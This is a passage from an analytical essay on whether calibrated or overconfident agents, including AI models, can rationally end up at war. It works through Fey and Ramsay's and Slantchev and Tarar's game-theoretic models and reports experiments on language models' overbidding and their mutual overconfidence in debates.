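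Burdzy and Pitman show that when one side knows everything the other knows, a gap of at least 1 − δ can occur in at most a share δ of contests, for δ under one half. A gap of at least 80 points can therefore occur in at most 20% of contests, and the example here reaches that limit. The limit is lower than the 33.3% that Burdzy and Pal's theorem allows, but in the example both sides are overoptimistic in every contest with such a gap.

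If only overoptimism counts, no pair of calibrated agents can do worse, whatever each of them knows. Their claims can add up to s or more, for s between 1 and 2, in at most a share 2 − s of contests. To prove this, call a claim high if it is at least s − 1. When two claims add up to s or more, both must be high, since neither can exceed one. Let t be the share of contests in which the claims reach s, j the share in which both are high, and m the share in which only one is. Calibrated sides win as often as their high claims imply, and each contest has one winner, so

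st + 2(s − 1)(j − t) + (s − 1)m ≤ j + m.

Since m is at most 1 − j, and j is at least t, this simplifies to t ≤ 2 − s.

This limit matters for bargaining because no deal is possible once the claims add up to more than 1 + c₁ + c₂. Calibration therefore guarantees an acceptable division in at least a share c₁ + c₂ of contests. That guarantee covers only 20% of contests if fighting costs each side 0.1 of the good, and 2% if it costs each side 0.01.

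An extreme example comes close to this worst case. Side 1 knows every outcome in advance and wins 790 contests out of 1,000, while side 2 always gives itself a 21% chance. With costs of 0.1 each, side 1 insists on at least 0.9 of the good before each contest it will win, and side 2 insists on at least 0.11. Their demands exceed the whole good by only 0.01, but that rules out a deal in all 790 contests. Side 2 never expects to win, so the cap on joint confidence does not prevent these wars. Side 2 could avoid them all if it recognized that side 1 refuses to settle only when it is certain to win.

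## The argument that an opponent's willingness to fight removes the disagreement

Fey and Ramsay argue that an opponent that could settle would choose to fight only if its private information led it to think itself strong. A rational side would always recognize this, so if it had expected to win, it should infer that it has overestimated its own strength or underestimated its opponent's. Fey and Ramsay hold that both sides will settle once they have drawn this inference.

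### How the dice contest unravels

In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, the players simultaneously announce whether they agree to play, and they play only if both agree. Suppose two sides decide on war this way. If either declines, they split the good evenly, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The even split is worth 0.5, so a side gains from fighting only if its chance of winning exceeds 60%.

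A side that considers only its own die will fight with a 5 or a 6. But its choice makes a difference only if its opponent also chooses to fight, so it should consider its chance against an opponent that fights. If the opponent fights only with a 5 or a 6, a side with a 5 can win only by tying and then winning the coin toss. Its chance of winning falls from 75% to 25%, so it should decline. When both sides see this, only a 6 is still worth fighting with. A side with a 6 can then meet only another 6, which gives it an even chance, so it should decline too.

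| Opponent fights with | Chance with a 4 | Chance with a 5 | Chance with a 6 | Worth fighting with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 5 or 6 |
| 5 or 6 | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | Nothing |

Fey and Ramsay set the cost lower, so a player with a 4 also agrees to play at first, but the game unravels in the same way. If a side holds the lowest number that either side would fight with, it cannot beat any opponent who is willing to fight, so it should drop out.

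A single step of this reasoning corrects the average forecast. In the 4,000 contests where both sides hold a 5 or a 6, their forecasts from their own dice average 83.3%, but each side wins only half. If each side also considers its opponent's willingness to fight, a side with a 6 forecasts 75% and a side with a 5 forecasts 25%, which averages 50%. Both forecasts are calibrated within these contests. For example, a side with a 6 wins all 1,000 contests against a 5 and half of the 1,000 against another 6.

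Yet two sides that both hold a 6 still each forecast a 75% chance of winning. Their forecasts add up to 150%, and both prefer fighting to an even split. They can still disagree because of private information, since neither knows whether the other has a 5 or a 6. To remove the disagreement, each must also realize that an opponent with a 5 would have dropped out.

Eliminating fighting takes more steps of inference when differences in strength are finer. If each side draws a number between 0 and 1 instead of rolling a die, sides that consider only their own numbers both choose to fight in 16% of contests. One step of inference reduces this to 2.6% and a second to 0.4%, but no finite number of steps reduces it to zero.

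The argument works only if both sides reason this way. If side 2 considers only its own die and side 1 knows this, side 1 should decline with a 5 but fight with a 6, because a 6 wins 75% of the time against an opponent that fights with a 5 or a 6. They then fight in two of the 36 possible contests, compared with four if neither side draws the inference. After costs, side 1 averages 0.65 of the good in these fights and side 2 averages 0.15. Side 1 can therefore use the inference both to avoid bad fights and to choose worthwhile ones against a less careful opponent.

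### The theorem and its conditions

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for a large class of conflicts. They assume a common prior and three further conditions: both sides know that war is inefficient, war requires the consent of both, and war is self-evident just before it begins.

War is inefficient if fighting always causes each side some loss and a settlement divides the whole good without any. Fey and Ramsay also allow bargaining to cause losses, as long as fighting causes larger ones.

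Under the consent condition, either side can choose a settlement even when the other stands firm. The terms may depend on the two sides' true strengths in any way, but not on what either side did to reach them. This is a strong requirement. Suppose the settlement always gives side 1 a share of 0.95. Side 1 will never fight, since even certain victory is worth only 0.9 after costs. When side 2 holds a 6, it would much rather fight than accept 0.05, but under this condition it has to accept. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, Slantchev and Tarar grant that the theorem is mathematically correct but call two of its assumptions implausible, and they object that no side can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war.

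War is self-evident if both sides always know when it is about to break out. The coming war is then common knowledge. Fey and Ramsay give the example of two countries with a hot line. If it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, at least one of them will want to call with an offer the other will accept.

The proof is short. Suppose there were an equilibrium with wars in it, meaning that each side's strategy was its best response to the other's, given what it knew, and that these strategies sometimes led to war. Take all the situations in which war breaks out. Each side can tell when it is in one of them, because war is self-evident. Each must also expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, or it would have settled. This remains true on average over all these situations. If p₁ and p₂ now stand for the two sides' average chances of winning in them, c₁ and c₂ for their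 average costs, and r₁ and r₂ for the average shares a settlement would give them, then

p₁ − c₁ ≥ r₁ and p₂ − c₂ ≥ r₂.

The two chances of winning add up to one because both are averages over the same situations, and the two shares add up to one because a settlement divides the whole good. Adding the inequalities therefore gives 1 − (c₁ + c₂) ≥ 1, which is impossible when fighting is costly. So no such situations exist, and no equilibrium contains a war.

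In the dice contest, each side announces its choice without knowing whether its opponent will fight. The proof still works because a side's choice matters only when its opponent fights, so that side should average over only those contests.

The theorem builds on Aumann's agreement theorem. Economists used similar reasoning to derive the *no-trade theorem*, under which two people cannot have common knowledge that both will gain from trading a risky asset. Fey and Ramsay replace the trade with a war and treat the alternative, a settlement, as uncertain too.

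Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, describe their conditions as a thought experiment and do not claim that real crises meet them. Under these conditions, war should break out exactly when both sides prefer it to a settlement, so if conflicting estimates could lead rational sides to war, they should do so here. Fey and Ramsay conclude that historians should look for other causes. For example, they ask whether German leaders in 1914 were really optimistic or instead feared, as their chief of staff Moltke wrote, that Russia would be too strong to fight in a year or two.

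### Errors the theorem can tolerate

Fey and Ramsay extend their result to leaders who ignore unwelcome news or fail to learn from silence. Suppose a leader's staff report every enemy mobilization and otherwise say nothing. A fully rational leader who hears nothing concludes that the enemy has not mobilized, while an inattentive one still thinks it might have. The result still applies to the inattentive leader, even though that leader's forecasts may be badly calibrated.

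The extension requires that a leader never rule out the true state of the world. It also requires that the sets of possibilities the leader considers in different states be *nested*, meaning that for any two sets, either they have nothing in common or one contains the other. The inattentive leader meets both requirements. After a report, the leader considers only mobilization possible; after silence, the leader considers both mobilization and no mobilization possible, so the second set contains the first.

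War is possible again if either requirement fails. A leader who has ruled out the truth, for example that defeat is certain, may choose to fight. Fey and Ramsay also construct an example in which nobody rules out the truth but one country's sets are not nested. Country 1 loses in states 1 and 3 of the world and wins in states 2 and 4. It recognizes state 2 when it occurs, but in state 1 it thinks the state could be 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state could be 2 or 3. In both cases it fails to rule out state 2 by reasoning that it would have recognized it.

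Country 1 puts its chance of winning at 60% in states 1 and 3 and at 100% in state 2. Country 2 cannot tell these three states apart and puts its own chance at 57%. If a settlement gives each country half of the good and fighting reduces each country's payoff by 0.05, both prefer to fight in all three states. A forecasting record would reveal country 1's mistake, since it loses every time it puts its chance at 60%.

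The argument also depends on the common prior. Fey and Ramsay show that any model with imperfect reasoners and a common prior is equivalent to one in which fully rational sides start from different priors. Two sides whose priors differ enough may therefore both choose war, even if each reasons perfectly. Two AI models with different training could have priors that differ this much.

### A calibrated agent that never draws the inference

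In all these cases, both sides understand that war is coming and consider only the situations in which it would come. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) examines players who do not. An *informationally naive* player correctly predicts how often rivals are strong and how often they take each action, but misses the link between a rival's strength and its actions.

In the model's simplest version, each player has either R or zero resources, with equal probability, and knows only its own. In peace, each keeps what it has. In war, the winner takes everything, less a cost. Suppose R is 100, the cost is 5, and a rich player beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich one 50% of the time. A rich player's overall chance of winning is 70%. Victory is worth 195 against a rich rival and 95 against a poor one, or 145 on average. The naive player multiplies 70% by 145, values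 war at 101.5, and prefers it to the 100 it already has.

The calculation is wrong because the more valuable victories are also less likely. The correct value of war is 91.5, so a rich player should prefer peace. The naive player is right that its chance of winning is 70%, so it is not overconfident in the usual sense. The paper proves that naivety always makes war look more attractive if stronger players are more likely to win and beating a stronger rival brings a larger gain. However, it acknowledges that direct evidence of leaders' beliefs is hard to obtain.

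Economists who study the same mistake in auctions call it *cursedness*. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, define a cursed player as one who knows how opponents are likely to act but evaluates its own payoff as if it could learn nothing about the facts from their actions. They show that a player can still make this mistake after any number of steps of reasoning about what the opponent will do.

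In the dice contest, a cursed side may know that its opponent fights only with a 5 or a 6, but it still puts its own chance of winning at 91.7% when it holds a 6 and 75% when it holds a 5. It therefore keeps fighting with either number, and two cursed sides fight in four of the 36 possible contests, however long they think about each other's plans. Partly correcting the forecast may not prevent a fight either. When only sides with a 6 still fight, the correct forecast for a side with a 6 is 50%. A side that moves three-quarters of the way from 91.7% to 50% still puts its chance slightly above 60%, so it fights.

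Such a side can be perfectly calibrated, since it does win 91.7% of all the contests in which it holds a 6. If developers train and test it on simulated contests that are always fought to the end, its forecasts will score as well as any forecasts based only on its own die can. The error appears only among contests in which the opponent could have settled but chose to fight. If opponents fight with a 5 or a 6, a side with a 6 wins 75% of those contests. An agent can therefore be right about how often it wins and how often opponents fight without ever checking whether it wins less often against opponents that choose to fight.

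### Whether people and AI agents draw it

People often fail to draw the inference in laboratory experiments. In one game that Cohen and Li discuss, a buyer bids for a company that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows its value. Suppose its value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. When the owner accepts, the company is worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. Buyers in these experiments still bid too much.

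The same mistake produces the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the object's value the most. Fey and Ramsay (2011) compare it to a related inference about war. If either side can start a war alone, a side's choice matters only when its opponent is not choosing to fight, so it should decide on that assumption. According to Cohen and Li, the winner's curse persists when stakes are high and bidders are moderately experienced, and fades only among extremely experienced ones. Construction managers who bid for contracts in their jobs did no better in the laboratory than students.

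In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) tested a game closer to war. Each player privately knows its own strength, and if either chooses to fight, the stronger player receives the higher payoff. Because compromise requires both players to agree, each should draw the opposite inference, that an opponent willing to compromise is probably weak. In the only equilibrium, everyone fights. The participants often compromised, so in this setting failing to follow the equilibrium reasoning made them more peaceful.

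Language models make similar mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), models bid in sealed-bid auctions for an object that was worth the same to every bidder. The winner paid its own bid, and models that won lost money on average. In *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), three small models played games with hidden information and were asked at each decision what they believed about the opponent's hidden position. Their stated beliefs differed from those implied by equilibrium play by 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their actions matched their stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance.

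*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether models could infer each other's private information from trades. Three AI agents with different clues traded in a market on a yes-or-no question that their combined clues would settle. In the two easier versions, the median market probability of the right answer was close to 100%. It fell to 73% in a harder version and to 50% in the hardest, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what others knew. Telling the agents the results of earlier markets did not help.

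Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. They did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where the markets had previously been confidently wrong and now stayed near 50%. Even that change would help to prevent war, since two sides that both put their chances at 50% can settle. Newer models may do better still. Agents would also avoid most of the fighting in the dice contest and its finer-grained version if they applied two steps of inference to an opponent's choice to fight. But the auction results suggest that models sometimes fail to take even the first step unprompted.

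## The argument that calibrated agents still fight when they bargain

Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes that the terms of peace are fixed in advance and that either side can choose peace on those terms. In most disputes the sides have to negotiate the terms, and a side that wants peace must offer something its opponent prefers to war. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a rational side may then risk war to get better terms, even if it knows the exact risk and both sides are perfectly calibrated.

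### One final offer

Two sides, S and D, dispute a good worth 1. D holds 0.2 of it and would rather fight than keep so little. S makes one offer. If D accepts, they divide the good on those terms; if D refuses, they fight. D is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and it knows which. S knows only that a share q of such opponents are strong. Fighting costs each side 0.1. (The numbers are invented, but the model is Slantchev and Tarar's.)

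After costs, fighting is worth 0.7 to a strong D and 0.3 to a weak one, and D accepts any offer at least that good. S therefore has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.7, D always accepts and S keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, a weak D accepts and S keeps 0.7, but a strong D refuses. S then fights a war that it has a 20% chance of winning, which is worth 0.1 after costs. On average the low offer is worth

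0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.7 − 0.6q,

which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 2/3.

Suppose q is 0.3. S makes the low offer, which is worth 0.52 to it on average. In 1,000 such disputes, 700 weak opponents accept and 300 strong ones fight. Before the offer, S puts its chance of winning a war at 48%, the share it would win if it fought all 1,000 opponents. A strong D puts its own chance at 80%, so the two forecasts add up to 1.28. After a refusal, S knows that D is strong and lowers its forecast to 20%, so the two sides agree about the odds by the time they fight.

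S knows before making the offer that only a strong D would fight, and it values the war accordingly, so it avoids the mistake that cursed players make. It also knows in advance that 30% of its offers will lead to war, but not which ones. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) similarly argues that war typically results from facts that neither researchers nor the participants can observe beforehand, and that nobody can therefore predict individual wars.

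The low offer makes S better off by 0.22 per dispute. That gain comes from weak opponents, who lose 0.28 on average across all disputes. The wars destroy the remaining 0.06. A strong D gets 0.7 whether it fights or receives the generous offer.

Slantchev and Tarar call S's choice a *risk-return trade-off*. In general, S makes the low offer when q is below

g / (g + c₁ + c₂),

where g is the difference between a strong and a weak D's chance of winning, here 0.4. Cheaper wars make S more willing to take the risk. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, S would make the low offer unless it was more than 95% sure that D was strong.

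Secret alliances can put states in this position. Bas and Schub conclude in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016) that bargaining fails when a state's hidden capabilities are greater than its opponent expects.

### Fighting when both sides would accept a deal

With costs of 0.1 each, the sides' own forecasts rule out any deal once they add up to more than 1.2. But S sometimes risks war even when the sum is lower. The generous offer is always worth 0.30 to S, so S makes the low offer whenever that is worth more.

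| Chance that D is strong | S's forecast of winning | Sum of forecasts if D is strong | Value of the low offer to S | S offers | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 30% | 48% | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 60% | 36% | 1.16 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 80% | 28% | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0% |

In the third row, S puts its chance of winning at 36%, so it would accept any share above 0.26 rather than fight at those odds. A strong D would accept anything above 0.7. Giving D 0.72 and S 0.28 would therefore satisfy both, but S doesn't propose this because the low offer is worth 0.34 to it on average, since four opponents in ten are weak and will accept it.

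This happens at any level of costs. The forecasts leave no room for a deal only when q is below 1 − (c₁ + c₂)/g, which is always lower than the point at which S stops making the low offer (0.5 versus 0.67 in the example). If fighting cost each side 0.2, the forecasts could never add up to more than the new threshold of 1.4, but S would still make the low offer whenever q was below 0.5. Calibration guarantees that an acceptable division exists in some share of contests, but the two sides may still fight because no one proposes it.

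Perfect information about D would prevent these wars, but an improvement that leaves S's information imperfect can cause wars. Fey shows that rational learning can raise the risk of war, because new information changes what the sides demand. Suppose 800 of S's 1,000 opponents are strong. S always makes the generous offer, and there are no wars. Now S receives an intelligence report on each opponent that is right 80% of the time. The reports describe 160 of the 200 weak opponents and 160 of the 800 strong ones as weak. S therefore thinks an opponent described as weak is equally likely to be strong or weak, so it makes the low offer, and the 160 strong opponents in this group fight. S's forecasts are still calibrated and have more resolution than before.

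### Whether both sides choose the war

Fey and Ramsay object that in models of this kind D can start a war without S's consent. They argue that the optimism of both sides cannot explain a war that one side can impose on the other.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that S could have ensured peace by offering slightly more than 0.7, just as D could have by accepting the low offer. War breaks out only if neither does. They admit that S's power to ensure peace is weaker here than in the theorem, because it depends on D accepting any offer better than war. But they object that the theorem gives each side far too much power by letting it impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, remark that if sides had this power, the United States could have won against the insurgents in Iraq by declining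 to fight them.

The appendix also shows that the theorem fails if standing firm gets a side even slightly better terms. Suppose the settlement is an even split, but S gets 0.6 if it stands firm and D gives way. A weak D gives way, since 0.4 is better than the 0.3 it expects from fighting, but a strong D fights. By standing firm, S gains 0.1 against a weak D and loses 0.4 against a strong one, so it stands firm whenever it thinks the chance that D is strong is below 20%.

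Slantchev and Tarar point out that the advantage can be as small as one likes, but a small advantage also limits the risk of war. If standing firm gives S only an extra 0.01, S will stand firm only when the chance that D is strong is below about 2.4%, so the risk of war can be no higher than that.

### Which forecasts count

By the time the fighting starts in the example, S is no longer optimistic. It would offer 0.7 if it could offer again. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism cannot be the cause of such a war, because it has disappeared before the fighting starts.

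Slantchev and Tarar show that some optimism can remain after D refuses an offer if D has more than two possible strengths. In their numerical example, D's chance of winning is 75%, 50% or 25%, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If the three are equally likely, S's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest D accepts. S puts its own chance of winning at 50% before the offer and 37.5% after a refusal. The strongest D puts its chance at 75%, so their forecasts still add up to 112.5% when the war begins. Even if S could make one more, final offer, it would propose 0.4, which the strongest D would also refuse.

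This comparison assumes that D didn't expect a second offer when it refused the first. If D had expected one, it might have refused even if it was weak, hoping for better terms.

Both sides know that D has refused, so the agreement theorem requires their average forecasts over all refusals to add up to one. D's forecasts average 62.5%, and S's forecast is 37.5%. Both sides can therefore be overoptimistic on the eve of some wars, but not on average across all of them.

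The forecasts from before the offer matter more for explaining the war, because they reflect the uncertainty that led S to make the offer. In the original example, a developer who saw only the forecasts made after a refusal would find the two agents in perfect agreement, and might wrongly conclude that S's ignorance of D's strength had nothing to do with the war.

### Whether the order of moves causes the war

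Fey and Ramsay also argue that the rules of the game force S to fight a war it no longer wants. A hot line like the one in their earlier example would let S make a better offer.

Slantchev and Tarar test this argument with a game in which S responds to each refusal by either letting the war begin or making another offer, with no limit on the number of offers. In their example, S starts with 0.8 of the good and would get at most 0.5 from a war, so it never lets one begin. Because D cannot fight without S's permission, S never has to concede anything either. Every equilibrium is peaceful, and D keeps its 0.2 indefinitely, even though fighting would be worth 0.3 to a weak D and 0.7 to a strong one. Slantchev and Tarar consider this result absurd and conclude that any sensible model needs a point at which a refusal leads to war, since otherwise D could not pressure S into offering more.

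Their game gives S a veto over war. With an ordinary hot line, S could call with another proposal, but D could still attack. The extra offer might not help much, because if D expected a refusal to bring a better offer, a weak D would refuse too, and S would learn nothing from the refusal.

The bargaining rules still affect how often wars occur. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that some scholars model a crisis as a contest of endurance, some as an unlimited exchange of offers, and others as a short series of choices. Slantchev and Tarar write that Bahar Leventoğlu and Tarar had earlier found that the risk-return trade-off is unavoidable only if one side has all the bargaining power. Otherwise there are several equilibria, and in some of them nobody takes the risk.

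### Why a strong side cannot simply say that it is strong

The wars in the example would stop if a strong D could convince S of its strength, since S would then offer 0.7. But claiming to be strong would not work, because if S believed the claim, a weak D would make it too and receive 0.7 instead of 0.3.

Slantchev and Tarar use this to explain why the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem does not apply to war. A trader with good private information about an asset wants to hide it so that the other party will agree to trade. A trader with bad information has no reason to pretend to want the trade, because the other party might accept, so willingness to trade is reliable evidence. In a crisis, both strong and weak sides want their opponent to believe they are strong. Willingness to fight is therefore weak evidence of strength unless showing it carries a real risk of war. A side that takes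 such a risk in order to be believed is sending a *costly signal*.

Suppose D makes the final demand in the same dispute and S accepts or refuses. A weak D could safely demand 0.5, since S would get 0.5 from fighting it. A strong D could demand 0.9, since fighting it is worth only 0.1 to S. But if S always accepted a demand for 0.9, a weak D would make that demand too. In one equilibrium, S refuses it two-thirds of the time. By demanding 0.9, a weak D would then get

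⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5,

which is no better than the safe demand, so it has no reason to bluff. A strong D averages about 0.77, which is more than it would get by fighting at once.

When S refuses in this equilibrium, it knows that D is strong. Both sides put D's chance of winning at 80%, and both know that fighting will reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. They fight anyway, because a demand for 0.9 is believable only if it often leads to war. If 30% of opponents are strong, 20% of disputes end in war when D makes the offer, compared with 30% when S does.

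Slantchev and Tarar note that optimism can also cause war when military preparations are expensive. A side that believes its opponent is weak may prepare too little and then find that its forces cannot make a strong opponent back down.

### Whether war requires optimism on both sides

Slantchev and Tarar claim that in their model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2016) reject this claim in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*. They see no sense in calling D optimistic, because D knows its true chance of winning. They also say the claim is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when q is at or below the critical value, which is also when S makes the low offer. They add that as long as S makes the low offer, war becomes less likely as S becomes more optimistic. In the table above, the risk of war is 60% when S puts its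 chance of winning at 36%, and 10% when S puts it at 56%.

Fey and Ramsay also prove that the claim fails if S has even a little private information about its own strength. In the 2011 version of the argument, they explain that a weak D must then sometimes fight too, but that the probability of this shrinks to zero as S's private information does. Fey and Ramsay question whether optimism is the right name for the cause of these wars, but they do not suggest that rational sides would avoid them.

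The 2011 paper also gives an example in which war occurs without any joint overoptimism. Two countries are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. Suppose a strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time, countries of equal strength have even chances, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong country then puts its chance of winning at 70%, and a weak one at 30%. Country 1 makes a final offer. Fey and Ramsay prove that in every equilibrium a strong country 2 refuses it, whether country 1 is strong or weak.

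A strong country 2 therefore always fights a weak country 1, even though their forecasts of 70% and 30% add up to 100%. Country 1 knows that it is weak. It would keep only 0.15 if it conceded enough to satisfy a strong opponent that recognized its weakness. It can instead demand slightly less than 0.55, which a weak country 2 would accept. Half of its opponents are weak, so this gamble is worth about 0.30 on average.

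### Wars that either side can start

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, drop the assumption that either side can impose peace. In their model, either side can start a war, and peace requires both to accept a settlement fixed in advance. They call a side optimistic if, judging only by its own information, it prefers war to that settlement.

In their first example, the settlement is an even split, and each country is equally likely to have a new weapon, such as poison gas, only a defense against it, or neither. A country with the weapon beats a country with neither 90% of the time, but beats one with only the defense just 30% of the time. All other pairings are even. Suppose fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, so a country prefers war only if its chance of winning is above 55%.

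Either country can start a war, so each one's choice matters only if its opponent would settle. In the only equilibrium, the countries that would settle are the ones without the weapon.

| Country has | Average chance of winning | Chance against opponents that would settle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 56.7% | 60% | Fight |
| Only the defense | 56.7% | 50% | Settle |
| Neither | 36.7% | 50% | Settle |

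Mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this example. Two countries with only the defense settle, even though both are optimistic and their forecasts add up to 1.13. A country with the weapon and a country with neither technology fight, although their forecasts add up to only 0.93. This second result depends on the fixed settlement, because the country with neither technology would accept much less than half to avoid a war but has no way to offer this.

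Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in games of this kind. Whenever an equilibrium includes wars, at least one of them occurs without both sides being optimistic. If both sides were optimistic in every war, their average chances of winning across all the wars would add up to more than one, which is impossible. The result also holds for leaders who ignore bad news, as long as their reasoning meets the conditions Fey and Ramsay used in 2007.

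Optimism on one side does matter, because if either country could ever be optimistic, every equilibrium without randomized choices includes some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay's 2011 paper compares this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are there, but either student can turn it on alone.

The second example shows that war is possible even if neither side could ever be optimistic. One of three equally likely types of country has a hidden vulnerability, and the other two types beat it 65% of the time. All other pairings are even. A country without the vulnerability puts its chance of winning at 55%. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.45 to that country, so it would prefer an even split.

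In one equilibrium everyone settles, but in another every country without the vulnerability attacks, and war breaks out in eight contests out of nine. If such a country expects the others to attack, its own choice matters only when its opponent is vulnerable. It would then have a 65% chance of winning, which is enough to justify attacking. The countries' forecasts from their own information are perfectly calibrated and the same in both equilibria, so whether they fight depends on what each expects the other to do.

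## The argument that ordinary miscalibration is the larger danger

The arguments so far assume calibrated agents, but some people would object that few AI systems are calibrated and that disagreements between ideal agents are a small part of the problem. Calibration limits how often both sides can be confident of winning, and it makes their estimated chances of winning add up to 100% on average. Without it, two overconfident agents could each claim a 90% chance of winning every contest they enter. On this view, developers should first train agents to be calibrated, because that would remove most of the overoptimism.

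The argument needs evidence that present AI systems misjudge their chances in contests. The most direct evidence comes from debates between language models.

### Debates that both sides expected to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions, such as whether all G20 countries should have to join a single carbon market. Each debate had opening, rebuttal and final rounds. After every speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained its reasoning.

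Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four settings. In one setting, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that the copy was equally competent. In one of these three, they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they made the bets public.

| Setting | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both closed above 50% | Both closed above 75% |
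|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

When different models debated, both sides' final bets on winning were above 50% every time. Nine of the ten models raised their average bet between the opening and closing rounds. QwQ-32B ended highest, at 92.8%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, reasoning models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

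Telling the models that their chance was 50% brought the average opening bet to 50.0%, although the averages for individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. The average then rose gradually to 57.1%. Only o3-mini bet 50% at the start and end of every debate.

Prasad and Nguyen also tested a less explicit hint, telling each model that it faced a highly skilled debater when its opponent was again a copy of itself. The opening bets averaged 63.9%, compared with 64.1% when they had described the opponent as an equal, but the bets then rose by 6.7 points over the debate instead of 11.1. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise further, to 3.1 points. In both tests the closing bets still averaged more than 70%.

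### Which figures show miscalibration

Calibrated agents with different information can both claim at least a 75% chance of winning in up to a third of contests, so Prasad and Nguyen are wrong to call it logically impossible for both sides to claim more than 75%. A single debate where this happens doesn't prove miscalibration. But it happened in 37 of 60 debates between different models, and calibrated agents could do so in at most 20.

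When copies debated each other, both sides closed above 75% in 21 debates with private bets and 20 with public bets, which is right at the cap. These counts alone would not rule out calibration, but a calibrated record at the cap requires one side to claim 0% in all the remaining contests. With private bets, both copies closed above 50% in 57 of the 60 debates, so very few debates could contain the low claims that calibration would require.

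The average bet is a simpler test. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' bets should average 50%, and an average closing bet of 83.3% is 33.3 points too high no matter who won. When copies of the same model debated each other, their closing bets averaged 25.2 points too high with private bets, 24.2 points with public bets, and 7.1 points when the models were told that their chance of winning was 50%.

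This test is useful because nobody can reliably tell who won. Prasad and Nguyen used a panel of six AI judges for the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of them. They also gave the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the wins, for no reason that Prasad and Nguyen could identify. With such an unreliable panel, we can't say whether a particular model deserved its confidence, but we still know that both sides can't have won the same debate.

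Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If the 60 debates between different models were independent, calibrated models would have less than one chance in 500,000 of producing closing bets this high.

Calibration is relative to a population of contests, so a model that puts its chance of winning at 83% might win 83% of its debates against a wide range of opponents, many of them weaker. This might justify the bets in debates between different models, but not those in debates between copies. Each copy had information before it bet that its opponent was its equal, so it could have distinguished these debates from others using only that information. If it were calibrated and used that information, its bets in these debates would average 50%.

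Private information can explain little of the models' disagreement by the end of the debate. Before its final bet, each model had read every speech except its opponent's final one. After the opening round, when each had seen only its own speech, the two bets added up to 146% on average. That total rose to 167% after the last round, even though the models then had much more information in common. A calibrated model can grow more confident during a debate that goes well, but its opponent should then lose confidence on average.

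Two models might judge the same speeches differently, as analysts do in Fearon's account when a problem is too complicated. That could explain why they disagree in a particular debate, but not why both sides err in their own favor in all 60 debates.

### How much overoptimism calibration would remove

The limits on disagreement between calibrated agents can be used to estimate how much of the debaters' overoptimism would disappear if they were calibrated. In the debates between different models, the two closing bets added up to 66.5 points more than 100% on average. For calibrated agents, the average excess is at most 25 points, counting contests without overoptimism as zero. This is half the largest possible average gap between their forecasts. Calibration would therefore remove at least 62% of the overoptimism in these debates, and at least half when copies of the same model bet privately.

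These are guaranteed minimums, and the real reduction would probably be larger. The dice contest produces only 16 points of overoptimism on average, and by the end the debaters had even less private information than the dice players.

Calibration guarantees much less about how often the two sides can reach a deal. Suppose the debates had been disputes in which each side lost 0.1 of the good by fighting, so that no division was acceptable once their claimed chances of winning added up to more than 120%. In at least 56 of the 60 debates between different models, one side ended more than 75% confident of winning and the other more than 50%, so no deal would have been possible. Calibrated agents facing the same losses from fighting would have an acceptable division in at least 20% of contests, which guarantees only that no more than 48 of the 60 debates would end in an impasse.

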